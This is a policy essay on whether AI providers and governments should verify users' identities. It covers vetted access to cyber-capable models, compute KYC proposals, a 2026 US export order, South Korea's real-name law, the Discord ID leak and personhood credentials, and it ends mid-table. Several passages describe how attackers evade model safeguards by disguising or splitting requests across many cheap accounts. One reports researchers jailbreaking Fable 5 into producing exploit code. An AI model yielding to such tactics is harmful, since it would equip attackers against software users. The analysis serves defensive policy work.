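Vetted access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access may be able to find flaws and build products that its competitors can't. The AI companies can also earn money from the restricted models.

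Anthropic's later programme is fairer in one respect, because Anthropic publishes the entry requirements and gives small testing firms a way to qualify. But Anthropic planned to move existing members of Project Glasswing into the top level, which preserved their advantage from being chosen first. OpenAI says that buying its services doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, but it still decides who gets in.

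Customers may worry that the provider will compete with them. In late October 2026, OpenAI told individual Blue users that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some objected that this could help OpenAI compete with their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

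The companies' control over access also makes their claims harder to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported that researchers lacked the access they needed to verify Mythos's performance independently. An outside body could approve researchers for this purpose and hear appeals from rejected applicants, but it would need enough technical staff to make quick decisions.

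### The open version still has to refuse

Vetting achieves little if a throwaway account can get the same help from the public model. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, and Opus 5.5, which the public can use, scored 67.6% with its safeguards turned off. Those safeguards therefore keep a good deal of dangerous ability from people who have never applied for vetted access.

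The 1.5% completion rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging, but the examples OpenAI published were direct requests. An attacker can disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and can keep trying from new accounts.

Suppose the safeguards stop 99.5% of disguised requests, and an attacker gets five tries on each account before a ban. With 100 accounts, the attacker has 500 tries and about a 92% chance of at least one success. At 50 cents each, as in the credit-farming example, the accounts cost $50. Banning each account after one try would raise the cost of 500 tries to only $250. Stopping 99.99% of requests would cut the chance of success in 500 tries to about 5%.

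The calculation treats every try as independent, so it probably overstates how much repeated tries help. One successful answer is also rarely enough for a serious attack. But when accounts are this cheap, stronger safeguards can help more than faster bans.

Stricter safeguards usually also block more honest work. Anthropic told Axios that it had deliberately made Fable 5 cautious at launch and that this could affect legitimate security work. More researchers then have to apply for an exemption, so delays and mistaken rejections in vetting do more harm.

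## Laws that would make providers identify their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which customers to check, so someone who fails a check at one company can try another that asks for less. A law could close that gap by making every provider check. But early American proposals dealt with the few organisations that train large models, not the people who use them.

### Checking who trains large models

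*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that the US government should require KYC from companies that rent out computing power, most of them cloud providers. The duty would apply when a customer's project was about to use as much computing as the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models at first.

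The provider would collect the customer's registration details, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. It would also ask what the computing was for and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a US export blacklist, had unclear funding or wanted far more computing than leading models usually need.

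Egan and Heim chose computing power as the control point because providers can measure it and withdraw it. A cloud company already counts the hours it rents out each chip, so it can apply a threshold without reading the customer's code or data. It can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. That difference still matters because the US now considers licences to sell certain chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

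The provider can work out a customer's total from its bills:

**computing used = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds**

For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, roughly the amount outsiders have estimated was used to train GPT-4. If the threshold were set there, a developer could avoid it by training for 15 days at each of four cloud companies and moving the unfinished model from one to the next. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though they too warn that antitrust law could hinder such sharing.

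Providers would also find it hard to confirm what a customer was doing. Training a model and running one for millions of people can both occupy thousands of chips, and some cloud services use encryption that prevents the provider from seeing what the customer is running.

### The Commerce Department's rule for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered many more customers, in an attempt to solve the problem of throwaway accounts on rented servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers who rent American servers can "quickly move to replacement infrastructure" after an attack.

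American cloud providers would have had to verify every foreign customer, including those who rented very little computing or were on a free trial. They would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. The department left out national ID numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. Each provider could choose its own method of verification, with or without documents. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

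The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would also have required providers to tell the department how they would stop people who failed verification from opening new accounts. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks on their own customers, and a provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that it knew had not fixed its failings.

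Providers would not have had to verify American customers, but they would have had to work out who was American. A foreign hacker could claim to be in the United States, so the rule required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who made that claim. In practice, providers would have had to do some checking on every customer.

The rule applied to services that let customers run software of their choice, which probably excludes chatbots and ordinary API access. But it would have covered a foreign malware developer who rented an American server to run an open-weight model. No AI company can ban that developer, so the cloud provider's identity check would add a new safeguard.

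In an earlier consultation, some companies and groups had told the department that skilled hackers would get past identity checks. Others worried that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the US. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The department did offer to let providers apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good enough programme for detecting and preventing abuse.

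The rule has been proposed but not enacted, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the more recent one in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and the checks by foreign resellers. The older order, from 2021, depends on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Trump has extended to April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The department could therefore still try to finish the rest of the rule.

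### Why checking developers doesn't justify checking users

Egan and Heim left the use of finished models out of their proposal. They also warned that a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would produce too much information to be useful. The amounts of computing involved show why their method wouldn't find a dangerous user:

| Activity | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
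| Training a model at the example threshold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Generating 400 billion tokens, the top estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax's copying in February | 8 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| Generating a million tokens for one person | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000001% |

These figures assume that the model uses 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token and performs about two operations per parameter. A person planning an attack might need far fewer than a million tokens.

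Checking every user would also be a much greater burden than checking the companies that train large models. If 100 companies train such models and a thorough check costs $10,000 per company, the total is $1 million, which those companies could easily afford. A $1 check on 500 million users would cost $500 million, and if 2% of honest users failed it, about 10 million people would lose access.

A stronger argument for checking users is that a finished model can be dangerous. Someone with Mythos can look for software flaws without training anything, so a check on training would not stop them. But this argument supports checking people who want dangerous capabilities, as vetted access already does. To justify checking everyone, supporters would also have to show that verified names would prevent much of the harm done through ordinary accounts, and that less intrusive measures would not.

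### The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government made nationality a condition of access to two AI models. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or giving any "foreign person" access to them, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order also excluded foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

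Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of Anthropic's models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

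The order took effect immediately. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Neither Anthropic nor the government has publicly said how the company was supposed to check.

Checking passports wouldn't have reliably shown who was allowed to use Fable, because American export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Someone with a French passport could be a permanent resident. An American driving licence wouldn't have been enough either, because states issue licences to foreigners. For business customers, Anthropic would have needed the nationality of every employee who used the models.

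Knowing everyone's nationality would not have fixed the safeguards either. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and a foreign intelligence service could have used a stolen American account.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. In effect, the government now approved employers instead of checking each person's nationality. On 30 June, he dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

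By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, share information about misuse more quickly and provide staff and computing for joint research. None of its published commitments involves checking users' identities.

### Whether the order led to ID checks

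Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) speculated that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to make the models available again. The dates make this unlikely:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Anthropic publishes a privacy policy that allows ID checks |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models |
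| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | The new privacy policy takes effect |

PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) confirms the policy's publication date, which was four days before the order. Fable 5 also came back a week before the policy took effect. The policy covers only consumer accounts, so its checks could not have satisfied the order, which applied to business customers as well.

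The order may still have given Anthropic a reason to use ID checks more often. The government can bring the restriction back, and the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A company that expects another sudden order might start asking users for passports even though no law requires it.

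### Disagreement over the order

Axios reported that the administration maintained Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. After the models returned, Lutnick presented the episode as a successful joint review that had strengthened American leadership in AI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had revealed nothing unusual, since less capable models could find the same flaws. It asked eight of these models to reproduce the exploit code, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but most of the models were public, so other researchers could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, restricting Fable 5 by nationality did little to keep this ability from foreign spies.

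In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard and whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first.

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software through the cloud was not an export. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the technology.

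The department could reply that distillation lets a rival extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay counters that export rules don't treat an ordinary program's source code as released just because a skilled engineer could reconstruct some of it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but its withdrawal may mean no court ever settles the point.

### Bills, state laws and China's rules

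The Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress in June 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to export-controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks this power now. The bill would not order AI companies to identify all their users. But if the department used that power to require licences for access by some foreigners, companies would face the same problem Anthropic did in June.

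The main state laws on the most powerful models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't require user identification either. They make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. It would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a leading model, much as Egan and Heim had proposed.

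The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. An age check need not identify the user, so such a law might do little about throwaway accounts.

China goes much further. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required users of services such as messaging and online publishing to give their real identities. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended this to services that generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Their providers must verify users' identities, for example through a mobile number or national ID number, before letting them publish anything. A draft of the later rules on generative AI repeated the real-name requirement. The final version left it out, but the earlier laws still apply.

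Because Chinese phone companies must register each SIM card to a named person, an AI company can meet the identification requirement with a text message and never see an ID document. The police can later trace the number to its registered owner. The check is quick and easy for users, but it takes away their anonymity and lets the state link them to sensitive questions. Criminals can also get around it by using a number registered to somebody else.

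### What banking shows

Banks have used KYC for much longer, and they find it expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that financial companies spent $274.1 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the US. The total includes work other than KYC. LexisNexis also sells compliance products, so it benefits when the problem looks large. The US agency that enforces the rules had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024, so almost all of the cost falls on the industry, and probably on its customers through higher prices.

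American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, but they largely ignored this rule from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting and evasion then both rose sharply. Some customers divided their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, a practice known as structuring. Users who split a malware project across several accounts do something similar.

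Criminals also hide behind shell companies, as MiniMax did when it set up a reseller. KYC checks are much weaker when a bank can't find out who owns its customer. From January 2024, the US required companies to report who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

There is less evidence about how much crime these rules prevent. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This is discouraging for such an expensive system, but the estimate doesn't count criminals who were deterred or convictions that relied on bank records. Researchers also can't easily compare countries with and without KYC, because international standards have led most countries to adopt it.

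KYC can also cost honest people their accounts. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risks between 2014 and 2016. It did not establish how many of the customers were innocent, but a bank can have good financial reasons to turn away people it believes are probably honest:

**expected profit from a customer = normal profit − chance of a fine × size of the fine**

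Suppose a bank earns $50 a year from a customer who has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100, so the bank loses $50 on average by keeping the account. It will refuse everyone with that risk profile, although 9,999 out of 10,000 would never have caused a problem.

An AI company facing similar fines would have even less reason to keep a free user with unusual documents or a customer in a poor country. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by punishing companies for careless checks rather than for every criminal who gets through, and by requiring them to offer an appeal. The Commerce Department's cloud rule included a version of the appeal requirement, since it would have required providers to have a procedure for helping legitimate customers who failed verification.

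Supporters of KYC for AI can fairly argue that records help investigators even when they don't prevent a crime. The Commerce Department made this argument about cloud resellers, saying that police can't trace customers whose identities the resellers didn't record. But bank checks are harder to avoid than an AI company's, because large sums are hard to move without a bank and most banks in the world apply similar rules. Someone who wants to avoid an AI company's checks can download an open-weight model and run it at home.

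## South Korea's real-name rule and the costs of collecting IDs

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea made its largest websites verify the identity of anyone who posted on them. The government wanted to reduce insults and libel. The rule left evidence on whether people behave better when somebody holds their name, and on what happens to the names after they are collected. Both questions also matter for AI companies.

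### How the rule worked

A 2004 amendment to the election law first required people to submit their resident registration number, a national ID number, before posting on election-related sites, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Around 2005, a series of anonymous attacks on private individuals led to calls for a wider rule. In one case, a witness posted a picture of a subway passenger who had refused to clean up after her dog, and within days strangers had uncovered her identity and her past.

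Parliament passed the wider rule in January 2007. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the 2012 judgment that ended the rule, it at first covered web portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site. The number of sites covered rose from 35 in 2007 to 153 in 2009 and 167 in 2010.

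Most sites paid a credit-rating agency to match the user's name against a resident registration number, phone number or credit card. Sites could also check people in person, by fax or through a government-approved certificate, but they seldom did. Users could still post under a nickname, and people who only read a site didn't need a check. The regulator also exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks, which it regarded as private. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $30,000 at the time.

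Each site had to keep the verification data until six months after the user's post came down. If the post stayed up, the site might have to keep the data forever.

In 2009, Google turned off YouTube uploads and comments for users in South Korea rather than check their names. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reported that users only had to change their country setting to post again.

### The SK Communications breach

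In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of SK Communications, which ran the Nate web portal and the Cyworld social network. South Korea then had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. Those registration numbers were meant to last a lifetime, unlike passwords, which people can change after a breach.

The real-name rule was only one reason the company held this data. Most large Korean websites verified identities at sign-up before 2007, and the regulator exempted social networks such as Cyworld from the rule. But the rule made it harder for covered sites to stop collecting IDs, because they could not legally delete the verification data of anyone whose posts were still up.

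Breaches also weakened the checks. The usual check required a name and a matching number, so a thief who had both could post as somebody else. The police would then trace an illegal post to the victim of the theft.

### Why the court struck the rule down

The online newspaper Media Today challenged the rule, as did three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. On 23 August 2012 the court unanimously found the rule unconstitutional.

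The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable way to pursue it, but they objected that the state had less intrusive options. Police could often trace an offender through a network address, websites could take down illegal posts, and courts could punish the author or award damages afterwards. An offender who used somebody else's computer would be hard to find, but identity checks had the same weakness because an offender could use somebody else's registration number.

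The judges then weighed the rule's benefits against its harms. The regulator's own research had found no significant fall in abusive posts, and users could move to foreign sites that didn't check identities. The rule also discouraged lawful speech, increased the risk of leaks and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't pass the usual check.

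The ruling left some checks in place. The court did not strike down a separate real-name rule for election periods until January 2021, according to Election Judgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). In 2022 it upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

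### Whether abuse fell

The regulator found that malicious comments fell slightly, from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. The rule was already in force for the last five months of 2007, so the two years don't give a clean before-and-after comparison.

Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger effect. They collected posts from two political forums and counted those containing any of 34 swear words. One forum, on a major web portal, let users post under nicknames. The other belonged to a newspaper and had always displayed real names, so the law should have changed little there. Cho and Kim compared the 60 days before and after the rule took effect, and did the same for the previous summer, when there was no rule:

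| Forum | Year | Posts with swearing, first 60 days | Posts with swearing, next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 2007 (rule begins) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames | 2006 (no rule) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 2007 (rule begins) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names | 2006 (no rule) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

When the rule began, swearing fell on the nickname forum and barely changed on the real-name forum, as one would expect if the rule worked. But the biggest drop in the table was on the real-name forum in 2006, with no new rule to cause it, so swearing evidently changed for other reasons too.

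Over six months, the share of posts with swearing on the nickname forum fell further, from 5.58% to 3.26%. But total posting more than doubled as a presidential election approached, so the number of posts with swearing rose from about 1,025 a month to 1,351. The people under attack may therefore not have noticed that the discussion had become more polite on average.

Cho and Kim also followed individuals who had sworn before the rule, and found that occasional posters became less likely to swear again while heavy posters became more likely to. Part of the overall improvement may therefore have come from a change in who was posting, rather than from individuals swearing less.

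Cho and Kwon (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*. They studied 13,219 comments on 26 news sites from the two weeks before the April 2012 general election. The government had announced that it would abandon the rule, and 21 of the sites had stopped applying it. Abusive language appeared in 18.1% of comments on the five sites that still checked identities and in 11.5% on the others.

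It would be odd if identity checks made people ruder, and the sites may have had different readers. Commenters who posted at least ten times wrote 48% of the comments on the sites with checks and 21% on the rest. Cho and Kwon still found more abuse under the rule after adjusting for how much each person wrote, but they could not adjust for everything else that might distinguish five newspapers from 21 others.

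They also found less abuse from people who logged in through a social media account, at 10.7% of comments compared with 17.0% for other users. Those accounts often showed a face or a profile to other readers, while the law revealed a name only to the website. Perhaps people care more about what acquaintances think than about a small chance of prosecution. The people who chose to log in this way may also have been more polite to begin with.

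Taken together, the studies suggest that the rule had at most a modest effect on abuse.

### What happened to participation

Cho and Kim found that people posted less on the nickname forum in the first 60 days, though the number of people posting held steady. After six months both numbers were higher than before the rule. On the real-name forum, participation didn't fall even at first.

This offers AI companies limited reassurance. Existing members of most large Korean sites had already verified their identities, so the rule required nothing new of them, whereas a ChatGPT user who has never shown OpenAI a passport would face a new demand. Counts of posts also don't show which subjects people stopped raising. A forum can become busier during an election while its members become more careful about whom they criticise.

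### How far the comparison goes

The victim of a public insult can complain and point the police to the post, but a conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so usually only the provider can notice a problem. The provider can also refuse a request without knowing the user's name, whereas a Korean website typically dealt with an insult after other people had read it.

The two checks are also meant to deter different people. Someone who posts an insult in anger may stop if they remember that the website knows their name, but a ransomware group plans ahead and can buy a stolen identity. If a real-name rule had only a modest effect on impulsive commenters, there is little reason to expect ID checks to deter professional criminals more.

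Research on China's 2017 real-name rule gives some support to this distinction. Li and Hui studied more than 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums and found that the rule reduced piracy only briefly and increased it in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found that posts on an investment platform became more reliable after the platform began checking names. People who post careless stock tips can easily take more care, but people who share pirated films have a reason to look for ways around the rule. Neither study covers hacking or violence.

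The Korean ruling also restricts only the Korean state. Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies and can ask for ID, and a user who objects can switch to another provider. If a law required every provider to check IDs, users would mostly lose that choice, and the court's reasoning would apply more directly.

### The Discord leak

A recent leak shows how ID images can remain on file after the check they were collected for. On 9 October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says the hackers got in through a customer-service contractor, 5CA, and wanted a ransom. They also accessed names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and users' messages to support staff.

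Discord had told users that it deleted scanned IDs as soon as the check was complete. But Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* explains that the stolen images came from people who had appealed a decision about their age by sending their IDs to customer support, where the images stayed in their case records. No regulator had required Discord to store them.

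In June 2026, Discord's published rules allowed it to keep an ID for up to 60 days after closing an appeal. The same limit may not have applied at the time of the breach. The length of storage largely determines how much a thief can take at once:

**IDs exposed = IDs received per day × days each one is kept**

If a company receives 500 IDs a day and keeps each for 70 days, a thief who breaks in finds 35,000. If the company deletes each one after a day, the thief finds 500. The thief can still collect another 500 every day until somebody notices, so quick deletion helps most when the company also detects intruders quickly.

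Outsourcing made it harder to tell who was responsible. 5CA denied that hackers had broken into its systems or that it had handled any government IDs for Discord, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*. 5CA suggested that human error might have caused the incident but gave no details. Most of the 70,000 users who had trusted Discord with their documents had probably never heard of 5CA.

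A provider that uses a specialist firm for ID checks, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, can therefore still leak IDs through its own support desk. People whom the automatic check rejects are most at risk, because they have to send extra evidence to get their accounts back.

### Who can't pass a check

About 800 million people, roughly one in ten, have no official ID, according to *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* by the World Bank's Eichholtzer (2026). That is down from 850 million in 2021. Most people without ID live in sub-Saharan Africa and in low-income countries.

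The figure overstates how many potential chatbot users lack ID because many of the people counted are children whose births were never registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Among adults in low- and middle-income countries, 95% have ID, but fewer than 70% do in eight African countries, including Uganda, Tanzania and Mozambique. Some people have an ID that a particular company won't accept, such as one stored on a phone.

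Having an ID doesn't guarantee that the software will recognise its owner. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested many face-recognition programs and found two kinds of unequal error:

- **False rejections**, where the software fails to match a person to their own photo, often differed between groups by a factor of less than three. With lower-quality images, they were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.
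- **False matches**, where it confuses two people, often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photos, they were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people.

A false rejection can shut an honest person out, although a second attempt often fixes it. A false match makes it easier for an impostor to use that person's passport. False matches do more harm when a provider checks each new customer's face against a list of banned users. At the earlier example's error rate of one in a million, a new customer has about a 1% chance of falsely matching someone on a list of 10,000 faces. The chance rises to about 10% for a group with ten times the error rate, and to 63% for a group with 100 times the rate.

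The software has improved since 2019. In a set of slides, Grother, a NIST researcher, shows one company's false rejections falling between 2017 and 2026, but warns that some organisations may still use old versions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that these systems still make more errors with Black people, women, East Asians and older people. An AI company could publish its own failure rates by group, which would inform its users better than an industry average.

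Many more people live in countries that a provider doesn't serve. China, which Anthropic excludes, has about 1.4 billion people. ID checks make country restrictions harder to get around, so a student who now signs up with a foreign phone number might lose access or turn to a reseller.

### Sensitive questions under a real name

People ask chatbots things they might not ask anyone they know. Someone may want to know whether a symptom suggests a sexually transmitted infection, how to leave a violent partner, or whether they are gay. In some countries, a question about the government can be dangerous. People may decide not to ask such questions if the provider has a copy of their passport.

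The Korean court thought this kind of self-censorship likely because people often don't know exactly what the law prohibits, so those who have to give their name may avoid posting even lawful comments. PSPD, a Korean civil-society group, makes the same argument in *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration*. Neither measured how many people stayed silent, and questions that people decide not to ask would be hard to count.

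How much privacy a user loses to an ID check depends on what the provider already knows. Someone who pays for ChatGPT by card has already given OpenAI their name, so a passport check reveals less about them than about someone who uses a free account with a separate email address. Someone this careful might be a criminal, but might also be hiding from an abusive husband.

Verifying users' names would make their chatbot conversations more useful to various outsiders. In a custody dispute, one parent might ask a court for the questions the other asked a chatbot about depression or alcohol. If the account has only a nickname and an email address, the first parent may struggle to prove whose it is, but an ID check would establish that. Judges can also make conversations public, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed, and those conversations may mention relatives and friends who never used the chatbot.

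Governments can demand the same records. Korean law let the police ask websites for users' personal data, and the court saw a significant risk that the police would use it for other purposes. Police can sometimes trace an anonymous user through a network address, but that takes time and may lead only to a shared connection. If accounts were verified, they could ask a provider for the names of everyone who had discussed a banned protest.

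A thief who steals an anonymous conversation about an affair may not know whom to blackmail, but a passport stored with it would identify the user. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that identity data will eventually leak, through hacking or because a company forgets to delete it. Keeping IDs and conversations in separate systems reduces this danger, since a thief would have to break into both. It gives less protection against a court, which can order the company to link them.

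### Limiting the checks and deleting the data

Supporters of ID checks can accept most of this and still defend a narrower system. A provider could check only people who apply for vetted access and delete their documents within hours. Most users would then keep their privacy, and there would be few IDs to steal.

Discord moved in this direction after the leak. In February 2026, it announced in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that it had dropped the contractor and that over 90% of users would never need to verify their age. Outside firms would do the remaining checks, tell Discord only the user's age group, and in most cases delete the data immediately. Face scans used to estimate age would have to stay on the user's phone. Users who refused a check would keep their accounts and lose access only to adult content and certain settings.

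An AI company could easily adopt the last of these ideas by letting people who refuse to show ID keep using the ordinary model. That would protect people without documents and those with private reasons to stay anonymous. Copying the rest would be harder for a company that wants to stop banned users from returning, because it has to keep some record of each person it has checked. It could store a scrambled document number instead of the image, or use a credential that proves a person is unique without naming them.

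Deletion also has to cover every copy. Discord keeps database backups for 30 to 45 days, and users had submitted the leaked IDs through appeals, outside the normal process. A company that promises to delete documents within hours would need to hold its support staff and contractors to the same deadline.

A limited system can also grow. South Korea applied its rule first to election sites, then to 35 large websites, and two years later to more than four times as many. An AI company can widen its checks faster than a parliament can, by changing its terms of service. Users would be better protected if the company published a list of the capabilities that require ID, committed to that list, and reported how many people it checked.

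When a company asks for ID matters as much as how often it asks. If it treats any conversation about drugs, weapons or self-harm as risky and asks for a passport partway through, a frightened parent asking about an overdose might close the window instead of looking for one. If it asks only when somebody applies for a specialist tool, such as one that writes exploits, the applicant can decide whether to show ID before revealing anything private.

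## Credentials that prove a person is unique without naming them

To enforce a ban, a company has to recognise a banned person who returns, but it may not need their name or a copy of their passport. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential from its issuer. The holder can show this proof to a website without revealing who they are.

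Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, urged governments and technology companies to develop such credentials. They worried that AI would let one person run large numbers of convincing fake accounts, and that websites would respond by demanding everyone's ID. Their proposal has two requirements:

- **A limit on credentials.** Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. It also makes the credential expire or regularly checks that the original holder still has it.
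- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** Each website knows the holder by a different pseudonym. The websites and the issuer can't connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity. To give each person only one credential, it could check a document such as a passport, scan a body part such as the iris, or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. The last two methods could include people without official ID. Vouching is weaker evidence of uniqueness, though, because someone with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

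Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of several issuers. If the only issuer were a government they distrusted or an organization that required an eye scan they didn't want, people would have to use it anyway or go without a credential.

### How the credential works

One possible design has four steps:

1. The issuer checks the person once, for example by looking at their passport. It records that somebody has used this passport, so that nobody can use it again.
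2. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials.
3. When the person signs up for a website, their phone proves that it holds the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one.
4. The phone combines the secret key with the website's name to produce a code. The website stores the code and gets the same one if the person signs up again.

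The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to her, she would be right about half the time, and would get 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts. A run like that convinces him, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. The phone does something similar with mathematical problems that only the holder of a valid secret key can reliably solve.

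A small calculation shows how one secret can produce different codes. Suppose the secret is 12, and two AI companies have the numbers 5 and 7:

**code = remainder when (company's number)^secret is divided by 23**

The first company gets 18 and the second gets 16, however many times the person signs up. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret key by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. The phone also has to prove that it calculated the code from a valid secret key. Otherwise, the user could send any number.

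### A ban that holds without a name

Suppose the first company bans this person, who then returns with a new email address and phone number:

| Account | Email and phone | Code |
|---|---|---|
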